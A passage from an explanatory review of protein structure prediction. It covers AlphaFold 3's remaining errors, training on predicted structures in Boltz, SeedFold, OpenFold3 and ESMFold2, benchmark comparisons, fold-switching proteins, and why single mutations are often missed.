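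The confidence heads are trained on quick runs but must score full ones, which could have made their estimates misleading. On PDB structures newer than the training data, Abramson and colleagues found that confidence still tracked accuracy well for proteins, nucleic acids and ligands. They did not remove close relatives of the training data from this test, so it is weaker evidence for unfamiliar molecules.

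### Wrong handedness, overlapping atoms and a single shape

Abramson and colleagues list several other errors that remain in the finished model. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which contain the same atoms joined in the same order but may act differently in the body. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure of each ligand with the right handedness, but its predictions do not always preserve it. On PoseBusters, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness. In one enzyme, it predicted the alpha form of a sugar acid instead of the beta form, which differs at a single carbon atom. One reason may be that such a change moves only a few atoms a short distance, so it adds little to the squared error in training.

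AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms on top of one another. In complexes of several identical chains, whole chains have overlapped. The training loss has no penalty for overlaps, so the program mainly deals with them afterwards, when it ranks its candidate structures. On PoseBusters, it divided a structure's ranking score by 100 if the ligand overlapped the protein or had the wrong handedness, which put that structure below almost any without these faults. The penalty doesn't correct the structures, so it only helps if at least one of the 25 candidates has neither fault. Nearly all the remaining overlaps were in protein–nucleic acid complexes with more than 100 nucleotides and more than 2,000 residues.

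The network generally predicts one static shape, although many proteins move between several. Cereblon, a human protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with a drug and, in all ten samples, without one. Abramson and colleagues found that neither new seeds nor new noise reproduced the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution, although a diffusion module can in principle produce a different structure from each new sample of noise.

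## 2024 to 2026: training on millions of predicted structures and on new experiments

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its training code and under a restrictive licence, so other groups rebuilt it from the published description and trained their own versions. These groups now continue the work, as DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team by the summer of 2026 and many of the team's members had moved more than a year earlier, according to Randolph.

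The new models mostly keep AlphaFold 3's trunk and diffusion module and differ more in their training data. All of them use distillation, meaning they train partly on structures predicted by other models.

### Dataset size and sampling share

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much a network learns from it, because learning also depends on the dataset's sampling share, the fraction of training examples that the program draws from it. If a training set holds 200,000 experimental structures and 20 million predicted ones, 99% of the structures are predictions, but the program can still draw half of its examples from the experimental ones.

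| Model | Teachers | Predicted structures | Filter | Predictions as a share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold 2 | About 270,000 | Large, varied alignments | 50%, then none at the end |
| Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 2, Boltz-1 | About 5 million single chains, plus complexes | Lenient for single chains, strict for complexes | 40% |
| SeedFold | AlphaFold 2 | 26.4 million | pLDDT of at least 80 for 3.3 million of them | 50% |
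| OpenFold3, first preview | AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold-Multimer | About 13 million | Not given | About 50% |
| OpenFold3, second preview | AlphaFold 2, first preview | About 13 million proteins and 125,000 RNAs | Alignment size for some proteins, predicted error for RNA | Not given |

Boltz-1, from a group based mainly at MIT, has the simplest training scheme. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) used the AlphaFold 2 predictions that OpenFold's developers had released. For 53,000 steps of 128 examples each, the network trained equally on these predictions and on the PDB, seeing each prediction about 13 times. It then trained for 15,000 steps on experimental structures alone. Training took about a quarter as much computation as AlphaFold 3's. The two models did about equally well on 541 recent structures. AlphaFold 3 had a slightly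 higher mean lDDT, which Wohlwend and colleagues attributed to its extra predicted structures of RNA and DNA.

For the next version, *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) made such structures themselves. They used Boltz-1 as a second teacher for RNA chains, proteins bound to DNA or ligands, and some immune-system complexes, and kept AlphaFold 2 as the teacher for single protein chains. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* reports that 60% of the training examples came from experiments and simulations, 30% from AlphaFold 2 and 10% from Boltz-1. It also reports that a single chain needed a confidence of only 50 out of 100, while a complex needed an ipTM of at least 0.85 and a low predicted distance error. The stricter filter for complexes makes sense if the teachers are much less reliable on them than on single chains.

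Passaro and colleagues tested Boltz-2 on structures from 2024 and 2025 that differed significantly from the training data. It improved on Boltz-1 most for RNA and for proteins bound to DNA, the two kinds of structure for which they had added the most predictions. They say this suggests that distillation, or training on predicted structures, could be important. Boltz-2 also trained for longer, on larger crops and on newer experimental data. But those changes should have helped with other molecules too, so the larger gains for RNA and DNA-bound proteins are some evidence that the added predictions mattered.

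### Using 26 million predictions

*SeedFold*, a 2025 paper from the technology company ByteDance, has the largest set of predictions in the table. Zhou, Lu and colleagues took 3.3 million mostly short proteins from the AlphaFold database, then used AlphaFold 2's weights to predict structures for 23 million longer sequences from the metagenomic database MGnify. Only about 2 million of the MGnify proteins fitted into existing groups of related proteins in the AlphaFold database, so the new set added a lot of variety.

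The network trained for 100,000 steps of 256 examples, or 25.6 million examples in all. Multiplying this by each sampling share gives the number of examples from each source:

| Source | Structures | Sampling share | Examples drawn | Average draws per structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 180,540 | 0.50 | 12.8 million | 71 |
| AlphaFold database | 3.3 million | 0.08 | 2.0 million | 0.6 |
| MGnify | 23.1 million | 0.42 | 10.8 million | 0.5 |

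If the program drew the MGnify proteins at random, it never used about 63% of them, so SeedFold trained on about 10 million different predictions rather than 26 million, and rarely trained on one twice. AlphaFold 2 trained on each of its 355,993 predictions about 24 times. A larger set would hardly have changed SeedFold's training, because the program did not use all of the set it had.

On FoldBench, SeedFold predicted 53.2% of antibody complexes acceptably, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. It was slightly better on single proteins, with a mean lDDT of 0.889 against 0.88. It was worse on RNA alone (0.50 against 0.53) and on proteins bound to DNA (72.6% against 79.2%). The predicted structures used to train SeedFold were all single proteins, which may partly explain this pattern, though it did better than AlphaFold 3 on proteins bound to RNA.

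The effect of the data cannot be separated from that of the network on this benchmark, because Zhou and colleagues also increased the number of features in each cell of the pair representation from 128 to 512. In their comparison, widening the representation improved accuracy more than adding layers did, and most of the gain came from the first doubling, to 256.

### OpenFold3 and the errors in its training data

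OpenFold3 comes from the consortium that grew out of the OpenFold project. Predicted structures make up 97% of its training dataset, according to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*. NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, which covers the first preview from October 2025, reports that training used about 20 million crops, drawn with AlphaFold 3's sampling weights. Under those weights, however, experimental structures make up about half of the examples used in training.

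The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes the second preview. For each of 13 million proteins, the team predicted two structures with AlphaFold 2's weights, one with templates and one without, and kept the one with the higher confidence. From 10 million candidate sequences, it also removed 2 million whose alignments had too few effectively different sequences. For RNA, the team trained on structures predicted by the first preview, keeping only those with an average predicted distance error below 2 Å, about 125,000 in all.

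Many of these RNA structures were faulty because a mathematical library on the AMD processors that produced them had made their chemistry less realistic. The team noticed only after training the second preview on them. The filter could not detect the fault because it used the first preview's estimate of its own distance errors and did not check the chemistry. The team has since replaced the structures in the public dataset.

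The first preview also had a bug that caused its confidence head, which estimates the model's errors, to learn from wrongly measured errors. The code applied the 15 Å limit of lDDT incorrectly, so the choice of atom pairs varied with the quality of the prediction instead of depending only on the true structure. The second preview fixed the calculation.

The second preview comes close to AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule. For proteins with ligands, part of the remaining gap comes from how the second preview ranks its candidate structures. The gap was smaller when the team used the known structure to pick each model's best candidate than when they used each model's own confidence scores, so the second preview can produce good structures that its scores don't rank first.

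In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data along with the code and weights. Researchers can now retrain an AlphaFold 3-style model on altered data, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with the first OpenFold.

### Removing the predictions during training

Zhou and colleagues tested whether SeedFold still needed predicted structures late in training. After 47,612 steps, they continued training two copies of the network, one on the full data and one without the predicted structures. The second copy immediately became substantially less accurate within protein chains. Its accuracy at the interfaces between molecules changed less, at least in the short term.

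Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the general-purpose networks in AlphaFold 3 and SeedFold have to learn from examples that rotating a protein does not change its structure, whereas AlphaFold 2's structure module has this built in. They argue that 180,000 experimental structures are too few to train such networks, which also do badly on small datasets in image recognition.

The ablation is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly. With the predictions removed, the network also trained on each experimental structure twice as often, which makes overfitting more likely, and on a different mix of single chains and complexes. A direct test would remove the predictions from the training of two networks, one with built-in geometry and one without, and compare how much worse each becomes. AlphaFold 2 had substantial built-in geometry and still gained from self-distillation,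 so a lack of geometry cannot be the only reason that predictions help.

Boltz-1 spent its last 15,000 training steps on experimental structures alone and still came out about level with AlphaFold 3, which seems to contradict SeedFold. Finishing this way is attractive because the last training examples contain none of the teacher's mistakes. But Wohlwend and colleagues did not report a version of Boltz-1 that kept the predictions to the end, so the final stage may have reduced accuracy without anyone measuring it. Training also switched to larger crops at the same point, which could have hidden a loss. On FoldBench's single proteins, where SeedFold's ablation suggests a loss would appear, Boltz-1 has a mean lDDT of 0.87, slightly below both AlphaFold 3 and SeedFold. The difference is small and could have other causes. The group did not repeat the experiment with Boltz-2, which *SSL for Co-Folding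 Part 2* lists among the models that use predictions throughout training.

Geometric rules can also be applied after training. When Wohlwend and colleagues checked Boltz-1's most confident predictions for overlapping molecules, strained bonds and wrong handedness, 57% failed at least one check. AlphaFold 3 failed in about 42% of cases. Their remedy, Boltz-steering, acts while the diffusion module removes noise. At each step, it calculates a penalty for impossible features and shifts the predicted atoms to reduce that penalty. It also keeps several candidate structures and, every third step, replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. With steering, 97% of the predictions passed every check, and accuracy stayed about the same. Steering does not change the network's weights, so the network makes the same mistakes without it.

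### Predicted complexes as training data

Most of the predictions in these training sets are single chains, because AlphaFold 2 predicts them reliably and quickly. The AlphaFold database may now provide complexes on a similar scale. *Protein AI Series Part 8*, an article on training data, describes a 2026 project that used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict the structures of about 31 million protein pairs. About 1.8 million of the 23.4 million pairs of identical proteins passed the confidence filter, but only 57,000 of the 7.6 million pairs of different proteins did.

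The project's researchers also checked the filter against proteins known to pair up or to stay single. The filter rejected about a third of the true pairs. About 86% of the proteins that passed did form pairs, so a model trained on the accepted structures would still learn from some interfaces that do not exist. Self-distillation carries the same risk of confident mistakes, but here the check gives an estimate of how common they are.

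Some of the accepted structures contain information that single-chain predictions lack. In certain pairs, each chain supplies a piece that completes the other's fold. AlphaFold gives these proteins a pLDDT of 50 to 60 when predicted alone and 80 to 85 when predicted as a pair. Training only on single chains would teach a network poor structures for them.

### ESMFold2 and its language model

ESMFold2, which the research institute Biohub released in May 2026, gets much of its evolutionary information from a protein language model, a type of model trained on sequences alone. During training, the model usually has to restore hidden residues in a sequence, much as AlphaFold 2 restored hidden letters in an alignment. But the language model processes one sequence at a time and has to store what it learns about protein families in its weights.

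To predict hidden residues well across millions of families, the model has to compute features that reflect which positions depend on one another. A structure predictor can use these features as evidence about contacts without searching a database for related sequences.

This method can use far more data than training on structures can, because it can hide residues in proteins whose structures are unknown. Callaway and Naddaf report that ESMFold2's language model, which the same team introduced in 2024, trained on billions of proteins, including metagenomic ones. Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures for its ESM Atlas, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database contains. The team used the atlas to find structural similarities between CRISPR proteins, which defend microbes against viruses, and a gene-editing protein from a soil fungus.

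Biohub reports that ESMFold2 is more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on complexes of proteins, including antibodies. Outside measurements show a smaller lead. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, ran four models on FoldBench and scored the most confident of 25 predictions for each complex:

| Model | Antibody and target (%) | Protein and protein (%) | Protein and ligand (%) |
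|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52.4 | 74.1 | 61.2 |
| Protenix | 47.6 | 74.5 | 62.7 |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4 | 75.9 | 64.3 |
| OpenDDE | 59.4 | 74.1 | 55.3 |

The first two columns give the share of interfaces with a DockQ of at least 0.23. Protenix is ByteDance's earlier reproduction of AlphaFold 3, and OpenDDE is another recent model. ESMFold2 tied with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and led on other protein pairs by five interfaces out of 274. It trailed AlphaFold 3 on 18 multi-chain assemblies from the 2024 CASP round, with an average TM-score of 0.75 compared with 0.84.

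AlphaFold 3's antibody score here is 4.5 points higher than the 47.9% in FoldBench's own publication, although the two tests used almost the same interfaces. SeedFold scored 5.3 points above the published figure, which is hardly more than the difference between these two measurements of AlphaFold 3.

Jang and colleagues also gave ESMFold2 alignments, so their results can't be used to measure how much the language model contributes. It should matter most for proteins whose alignments contain few sequences. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Callaway and Naddaf that the biggest open question was how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones. His group had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual structures, particularly those from metagenomic data, which make up most of the new atlas.

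The models' errors differ enough that combining the models improves predictions. Jang and colleagues trained small networks to translate one model's pair representation into another's format, averaged the results, and passed the average to a single diffusion module. Adding the other three models' representations raised ESMFold2's success rate on antibodies from 52.4% to 62.9%. The method required no new structures and no retraining of the large networks, so each model had evidently learned something from the data that the others had not.

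### What newer experimental structures have added

New experiments can show that every existing model is wrong, which predicted structures cannot do because they contain only what the model that produced them had learned. The PDB grew by about 14,000 entries a year between the end of 2017 and the end of 2025. Yet Boltz-1, SeedFold and OpenFold3 all use AlphaFold 3's training cut-off of 30 September 2021 and keep the later structures for testing.

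Boltz-2 is an exception, with a cut-off of 1 June 2023. At the PDB's average growth rate, the later date adds some 23,000 entries, many of them near-copies of older ones. If ordinary PDB growth made a large difference, Boltz-2 should have an advantage over models with the older cut-off. The OpenFold3 Team compared Boltz-2 with one such model on protein–ligand complexes newer than both models' training data and found that the two performed similarly. Passaro and colleagues, who developed Boltz-2, say it improved only modestly on Boltz-1 partly because the two were trained on largely the same structures.

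The comparison is indirect, because Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 differ in many other ways. It is consistent with the retraining of OpenFold, in which 10,000 randomly chosen chains gave almost the same accuracy as the full set, and the variety of chains mattered more than their number. The OpenFold3 Team still expects its model to improve with newer data. Training the same network with both cut-offs would show whether newer data helps, and the consortium's release of its data makes this easier.

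New structures of the right kind can clearly improve predictions. ASAP Discovery, a project to develop antiviral drugs, ran a contest to predict how ligands bind to an enzyme from each of two coronaviruses, SARS-CoV-2 and MERS-CoV. Entrants received 770 new structures of similar ligands bound to these enzymes. The top six entries all used versions of Boltz-1 or AlphaFold 3 that the entrants had trained a little further, and some entrants also refined the results with physical simulation. Boltz-2 did clearly better than the unmodified Boltz-1 and about as well as the top five entries, so those five must also have beaten it. The additional training probably accounts for much of their lead over the unmodified Boltz-1. But the contest covered only two closely studied enzymes, so the result is weak evidence about other proteins.

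### Private structures and public programmes

Drug companies have unpublished experimental structures, often of their own candidate molecules bound to a target. Five companies have joined a federated training effort around OpenFold3, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (2025). In federated training, each company trains a copy of the network on its own computers and shares only the changes to the weights. A central program combines the changes into one model, so no company has to show its structures to the others.

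Such data would plausibly help, because the PDB contains few examples of many kinds of drug-like molecule, but claims about how much it has helped so far go beyond the evidence. *Protein AI Series Part 8* attributes the lead of IsoDDE, a proprietary model from Isomorphic Labs, to private experimental data rather than to its design, but offers no comparison that separates their effects. That would require training the same network with and without the private structures and testing both versions on molecules unlike those in either training set.

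Public programmes also plan to collect training data. LIGAND-AI, a partnership announced in January 2026, aims to build open datasets of interactions between proteins and ligands. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, reports that the partners want enough data to train models that can propose drug-like molecules for thousands of human proteins, with 2035 as the target date. The OpenFold Consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026 and plans to expand its data on them. These are still plans, with no gain in accuracy yet.

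Measurements of how tightly molecules bind are far more plentiful than structures. Passaro and colleagues used them to train a module in Boltz-2 that predicts binding strength from the model's own predicted structure and pair representation. The public training data included about 1.2 million binding values from drug development. Laboratories had made these measurements with different methods, so the training loss gave more weight to differences between molecules in the same experiment than to the absolute values. The researchers also left out measurements for which Boltz-2's structure had an ipTM below 0.75, because the module would have learned from a wrong structure to connect the measured strength with contacts that do not exist.

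On four well-studied drug targets, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with experiment. This approached the accuracy of detailed physical simulations, which take over 1,000 times as long. The training data excluded proteins at least 90% identical to those in the test, but could still include more distant relatives. On eight sets of unpublished measurements from the drug company Recursion, the correlation was above 0.55 for three sets, and performance was limited on the other five.

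## 2021 to 2026: proteins with few relatives, several shapes or altered sequences

Predictors now do well on most single proteins that have many known relatives and settle into one shape. They do worse when relatives are scarce or the protein has a second shape, and they often miss the effect of a small change in the sequence.

### Counting relatives

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops when the alignment depth is below about 30 sequences. To calculate depth, Jumper and colleagues weighted each sequence by one divided by the number of sequences at least 80% identical to it, including itself, so a group of near-copies counts as one. For example, an alignment of 190 near-copies of one sequence and ten distinct sequences has a depth of 11. They added up the weights at each position of the chain, leaving out sequences with a gap there, and took the median across positions. A protein can therefore have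 a depth in the hundreds and still contain a small domain with hardly any relatives.

The threshold explains why removing both the BFD and MGnify databases lowered AlphaFold 2's GDT score over five times as much as the two separate removals added together. The two databases overlap heavily. Suppose a viral protein has a depth of 10 in the ordinary databases, and BFD and MGnify each add the same 40 relatives. Removing either one leaves a depth of 50, which is still above the threshold, but removing both leaves 10.

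BFD contains 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater, and nobody has determined a structure for the vast majority. They still help AlphaFold 2 predict structures because it has already learned from other proteins how to infer contacts from co-variation. Each new relative adds a row to the alignment, which gives the model more evidence without retraining. But more sequencing can't help with a protein whose gene arose recently, or one that evolves so fast that search programs no longer recognise its relatives.

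### Prediction from a single sequence

ESMFold, which a team at Meta released in 2022, predicts a structure from the target sequence alone, without an alignment. It gets its evolutionary information from a protein language model called ESM-2. Its successor, ESMFold2, can also work this way. Relatives still matter during training, because a family with five known members gives the language model only five examples to learn from. ESMFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on average. It tended to do badly on the unusual metagenomic structures that Steinegger's group had noted and on sequences whose hidden residues the language model could not restore well.

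*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) cites evidence that ESM-2 can work out which residues vary together without the full sequence. This suggests that it recognises short stored patterns, which would be of little use for a protein family that was rare in its training data. AlphaFold 2 can use a newly sequenced relative the same day, while ESMFold can't use it until somebody retrains its language model.

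Designed proteins have no evolutionary relatives, but both programs often predict them well. Designers usually choose a sequence that makes one structure much more stable than any other, with regular helices and strands joined by short loops. When OpenFold was retrained, the network learned these local patterns most easily. Natural proteins also have to bind other molecules and catalyse reactions, so they contain long loops, buried charges and other irregular features that are hard to predict without an alignment. Selection also contributes, because many designers discard any design that AlphaFold 2 does not predict will fold as intended.

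Some designed proteins are still hard to predict. Sa1, a designed protein of 95 residues, changes from one fold to another with temperature, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one of them.

### Proteins that switch folds

Sa1 is a fold-switching protein: part of its chain can change from helices to strands or rearrange them completely. A natural example is RfaH, which helps bacteria read certain genes. One of its domains is a bundle of helices until RfaH binds the enzyme RNA polymerase and a particular DNA sequence, when it refolds into a sheet. KaiB, a protein in the internal clock of some bacteria, has 108 residues, about 40 of which change structure between day and night. Estimates of the share of all proteins that switch folds range from 0.5% to 5%, but laboratories have studied fewer than ten families thoroughly.

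In most changes of shape, a hinge bends or a loop moves, and most residues keep their neighbours. A fold switch replaces many of the contacts between residues, so an alignment may contain evidence for two sets of contacts that cannot exist together.

Chakravarty and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins with both folds in the PDB. All these structures were in OpenFold's training set, and so probably in AlphaFold 2's. The team scored only the part of each chain that switches, because including the rest would have raised the scores of wrong predictions.

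| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted (of 92) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, single chains | 11 |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-Cluster | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

SPEACH_AF hides parts of the alignment by replacing whole columns with the amino acid alanine. AF-Cluster divides the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes a separate prediction from each group. Reaching the combined success rate of 35% took more than 280,000 predicted structures. Another program had found evidence for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed one fold in 35 of these.

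About 30% of AF-Cluster's structures matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of its most confident structures. A biologist who kept only the highest-scoring predictions would have discarded many correct ones.

Chakravarty and colleagues then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins, each with a fold missing from the training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, and the others were Sa1 and a human protein called BCCIPα. AlphaFold succeeded on one, the relative most similar to the RfaH in its training data. AF-Cluster produced the helical form for four of the five RfaH relatives, but with low confidence. It also produced helices for two other relatives that do not switch. For BCCIPα, 54% of the predictions had the fold of BCCIPβ, a protein that is 80% identical in sequence but has a completely different structure. BCCIPα may be an unfair test, because its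 experimental structure includes a partner protein and it might resemble BCCIPβ when alone. However, AlphaFold still predicted the BCCIPβ fold when given the partner.

A sample of seven proteins, with one success, is too small to show much by itself. If the true success rate were still 35%, one success or none would occur about 23% of the time. Five of the seven proteins also belong to one family.

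### Cfold and the withheld shapes

Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, looked for proteins with a second shape published after AlphaFold 2's cut-off date and found only 38. To test more proteins, they trained Cfold, the network that Schafer and Porter later used, on data that left out one shape of many proteins. Cfold has almost the same design as AlphaFold 2 but takes no templates.

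They grouped PDB structures so that members of a group had a TM-score of at least 0.8 with one another, then looked for proteins with structures in more than one group. For each such protein, they put one randomly chosen shape in the training set and withheld the others, 244 in total. To get varied predictions from the trained network, they gave it about 100 different samples of each protein's alignment.

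Bryant and Noé evaluated Cfold on 155 proteins, leaving out those for which it could not even roughly predict the shape it had trained on. Cfold predicted 81 of the 155 withheld shapes (52%) with a TM-score above 0.8. It succeeded on 57% of moderate changes, those that lowered the TM-score between the two shapes by 0.2 to 0.4, but on only three of 17 larger changes.

A threshold of 0.8 is fairly lenient for the smaller changes. If the TM-score between two shapes is 0.78, an exact copy of the training shape scores 0.78 against the withheld one, and a small random movement could lift it over the threshold. This can't explain all the successes, because many predictions scored above 0.9 against the withheld shape. A network with AlphaFold 2's design can evidently predict some shapes that were not in its training data, at least when they are not too different from one that was.

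Which shape Cfold predicts seems to be largely a matter of chance. Of the 52 proteins for which it predicted both shapes, 42 change shape when they bind a small molecule, but the program receives no information about such molecules. Bryant and Noé found almost no relation between the network's internal representations and the structures it produced (rank correlation 0.02). The program's confidence score, pLDDT, did not identify the right shape either. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.52 for the withheld shapes, compared with over 0.9 for ordinary proteins.

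Only one of the 155 proteins was a fold switcher. When Schafer and Porter later tested Cfold on fold switchers, it succeeded on one of seven at a TM-score threshold of 0.6, and would have succeeded on none at Bryant and Noé's threshold of 0.8. Cfold produced only folds from its training data when given full alignments or random samples of them. The one success came from an alignment limited to one branch of the protein's family tree.

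Missing structures may not be the only reason for Cfold's failures, because it also had much less training than AlphaFold 2. Bryant and Noé used the weights from step 10,000, because Cfold's predicted beta sheets became less accurate after that. At 24 crops per step, Cfold had trained on about 240,000 crops by then, while AlphaFold 2 trained on about 10 million in its main round alone.

### Memory or evidence in the alignment

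Experiments with AlphaFold 2 also support the case for memorisation. Chakravarty and colleagues followed RfaH through recycling in ColabFold, a faster version of the program. The switching domain was a sheet after the first pass and became more and more helical over two recycling passes. ColabFold draws a new sample from the alignment for each pass, but each of these samples gave a sheet when the program made only one pass. The helices therefore probably did not come from the alignment.

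RfaH forms helices without its partners, so this result could reflect either a learned energy function or memory. The switching domain on its own is a better test, because in the laboratory the isolated domain folds into a sheet. When ColabFold received only the domain's sequence, with no alignment and no recycling, it predicted helices in all 25 structures. An accurate energy function should have favoured the sheet, although a single pass gives the network little chance to refine its first prediction.

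Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023) think the alignment plays a larger part. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, they began with a version of KaiB for which ColabFold predicts the less stable fold. With only the 50 most similar sequences in the alignment, ColabFold predicted the more stable fold. With the 100 most similar, it predicted the less stable one again. They concluded that some related sequences contain evidence for one fold and some for the other, and that the program predicts the fold supported by the larger group when it processes them together. By clustering the sequences, their method, AF-Cluster, predicted both folds with high confidence. Only one of 500 predictions from random sets of ten sequences came within 3 Å of the more stable fold.

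AF-Cluster also predicted that a little-studied variant of KaiB would mainly adopt the fold that is less stable in its better-known relatives. Wayment-Steele and colleagues determined the variant's structure by NMR and confirmed the prediction, which had an error of about 1.9 Å. This is good evidence that the method can assign a fold to a new sequence, but both folds were already in the PDB.

*ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* disputes the explanation. Predictions from single KaiB sequences, which contain no co-variation, came within 2.0 Å of AF-Cluster's on average. According to Lee and Porter, Wayment-Steele's group responded by further testing RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2. Of 345 groups of sequences, 12 gave a correct fold at least half the time. Shuffling the letters within each column, which removes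 co-variation but keeps the mix of amino acids at each position, made correct predictions rarer. Lee and Porter then gave the same 12 groups to Cfold, and none of its 1,200 structures matched an experimental fold.

These results are compatible, because co-variation in a small group of sequences may help AlphaFold 2 select a fold it learned in training, yet be too weak to specify a fold absent from the training data. Lee and Porter give an example of such selection. For a mutant of Sa1, AlphaFold 2 predicts one fold from the full alignment, but predicts the other when the alignment contains only the target and one relative with that other fold. No method they tried produced the right structure for pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune protein, whose fold resembles nothing in the training data. AlphaFold gives it the fold of the mature protein.

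Most of the evidence for memorisation comes from Porter's research group, but work on other kinds of proteins also supports it. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand-induced domain motion in enzymes* (2026) examines enzymes that change shape when they bind a small molecule. When the PDB contained more structures of an enzyme with the molecule than without it, AlphaFold 2 mostly predicted the bound shape, even though it cannot take the molecule as an input. The paper attributes this, and a similar bias in AlphaFold 3, to memorisation.

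### Getting other shapes out of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 rarely predicts a second fold when its diffusion module is given new noise, and Lee and Porter suggest that the trunk is responsible. The trunk passes the same pair representation to every run of the diffusion module. If that representation describes only one set of contacts, different noise will mostly produce small variations on one structure.

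One remedy is to change the trunk's input. In *Several multiple sequence alignment perturbation methods enhance AlphaFold3 sampling of alternative protein states*, Eriksson Lidbrink, Nissen and colleagues applied methods developed for AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3. These included sampling the alignment at random, dividing it into groups and masking columns. Several of the methods produced a wider range of shapes.

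Other researchers change the diffusion module instead of the alignment. Jun Ohnuki and Kei-ichi Okazaki added a repulsive force between the structures that AlphaFold 3 generates, which pushes them apart as the program removes noise. SOKENDAI (2026), the Japanese graduate university involved in the work, reports that this produced shapes the program rarely finds with its default settings. However, the force only makes the structures differ, so it cannot show which of them exist in a cell.

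Experimental measurements can supply some of that information. *Experiment-guided AlphaFold3 resolves measurement-consistent protein ensembles* (Maddipatla, Sellam and Bojan, 2026) steers AlphaFold 3 towards a set of structures that together agree with laboratory data. This suits a protein that moves between shapes, since many experiments measure an average over all of them. The method changes the predictions without retraining the network, but it needs experimental data for each protein.

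Researchers continue to publish new ways of dividing alignments, often tested on the same few proteins. *SF-Cluster* (2026), for example, reports roughly 17,000 AlphaFold 2 runs on KaiB, RfaH, Mad2 and a few others. AlphaFold 2 probably had both folds of the three named proteins in its training data, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can predict a second fold nobody has seen.

### Why single mutations are easy to miss

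A mutation that replaces one amino acid can destabilise a protein and cause disease, but AlphaFold 2 often predicts almost the same structure for the mutant as for the normal protein. Wayment-Steele and colleagues write that the program, with its default settings, has not been able to predict the effects of such mutations. Mehta notes that it is often insensitive to them, though some researchers have detected structural effects.

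The invented alignment from the first section shows how the other sequences can mask the effect of a mutation. Positions 3 and 7 always have opposite charges, so the average product of their charges is −1, which is evidence of a contact. Suppose a mutation changes the target's K at position 3 to E. The target now has two negative charges that repel each other, and their product is +1. With six sequences, the average rises to −0.67, but with 1,000 it would rise only to −0.998, leaving the evidence for the contact practically unchanged.

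AlphaFold 2 also receives the target sequence separately, so it could in principle learn to respond to the mutation. But its training data contain few examples of disruptive mutations, because laboratories can rarely determine a structure for a mutant that no longer folds. Most mutants in the PDB therefore look much like the normal protein. Mehta proposes that the triangle updates may also make the model less sensitive to mutations, by restoring consistency after a local change. If one contact becomes doubtful, the surrounding pairs of residues still imply that it is there.

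An unchanged prediction is often correct. The share of molecules that are folded at any moment is

share folded = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔG / RT)),

where ΔG is the protein's stability, the free energy needed to unfold it, and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. Consider a mutation that lowers the stability by 2 kcal/mol:

| Stability before (kcal/mol) | Share folded before | Share folded after |
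|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |

Nearly every molecule of the more stable protein keeps its fold, so the same structure is the right prediction, but most molecules of the less stable one unfold. AlphaFold 2 produces a single structure in both cases. It does not calculate ΔG, and its pLDDT does not measure stability.

Small energy differences can also determine which of two folds a protein adopts. Using AF-Cluster, Wayment-Steele and colleagues found three mutations that should make another version of KaiB prefer its second fold, then made the mutant and measured it by NMR. The share of molecules with the second fold rose from 11% to 86%, an energy change of about 2.3 kcal/mol. AlphaFold 2 predicted this switch when it was run without an alignment, so other sequences could not mask the effect of the mutations.

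Giving AlphaFold 2 fewer sequences from the alignment can have a similar effect. *Predicting Relative Populations of Protein Conformations without a Physics Engine Using AlphaFold2* (2023) describes predictions for Abl1, an enzyme that some leukaemia drugs target. With small samples of the alignment, the share of predictions in each shape changed in line with the shifts that mutations cause in the real protein, even for some single mutations. Abl1 is much studied, so AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on several of its shapes.

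Networks can also mispredict how mutations affect a protein's fold. Schafer and Porter tested Cfold on GB98-T25I, a small engineered protein that switches between two folds, and on two close relatives, one with one fewer mutation and one with one more. Neither relative is known to switch, but Cfold predicted both folds for all three proteins. Lee and Porter report that changing one to three residues can change which fold AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict for some fold-switching proteins, though not always in the direction seen in experiments.

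Deliberate searches have found much larger effects. In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023), changing five residues in proteins connected with COVID-19 led AlphaFold to predict very different structures, with about the same confidence as before. Nobody has determined the structures of the altered proteins, so some of the predicted changes could be real. But natural proteins usually keep their fold after so few changes, so most of these predictions are probably wrong.

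## 2024 to 2026: blind tests and molecules unlike the training data

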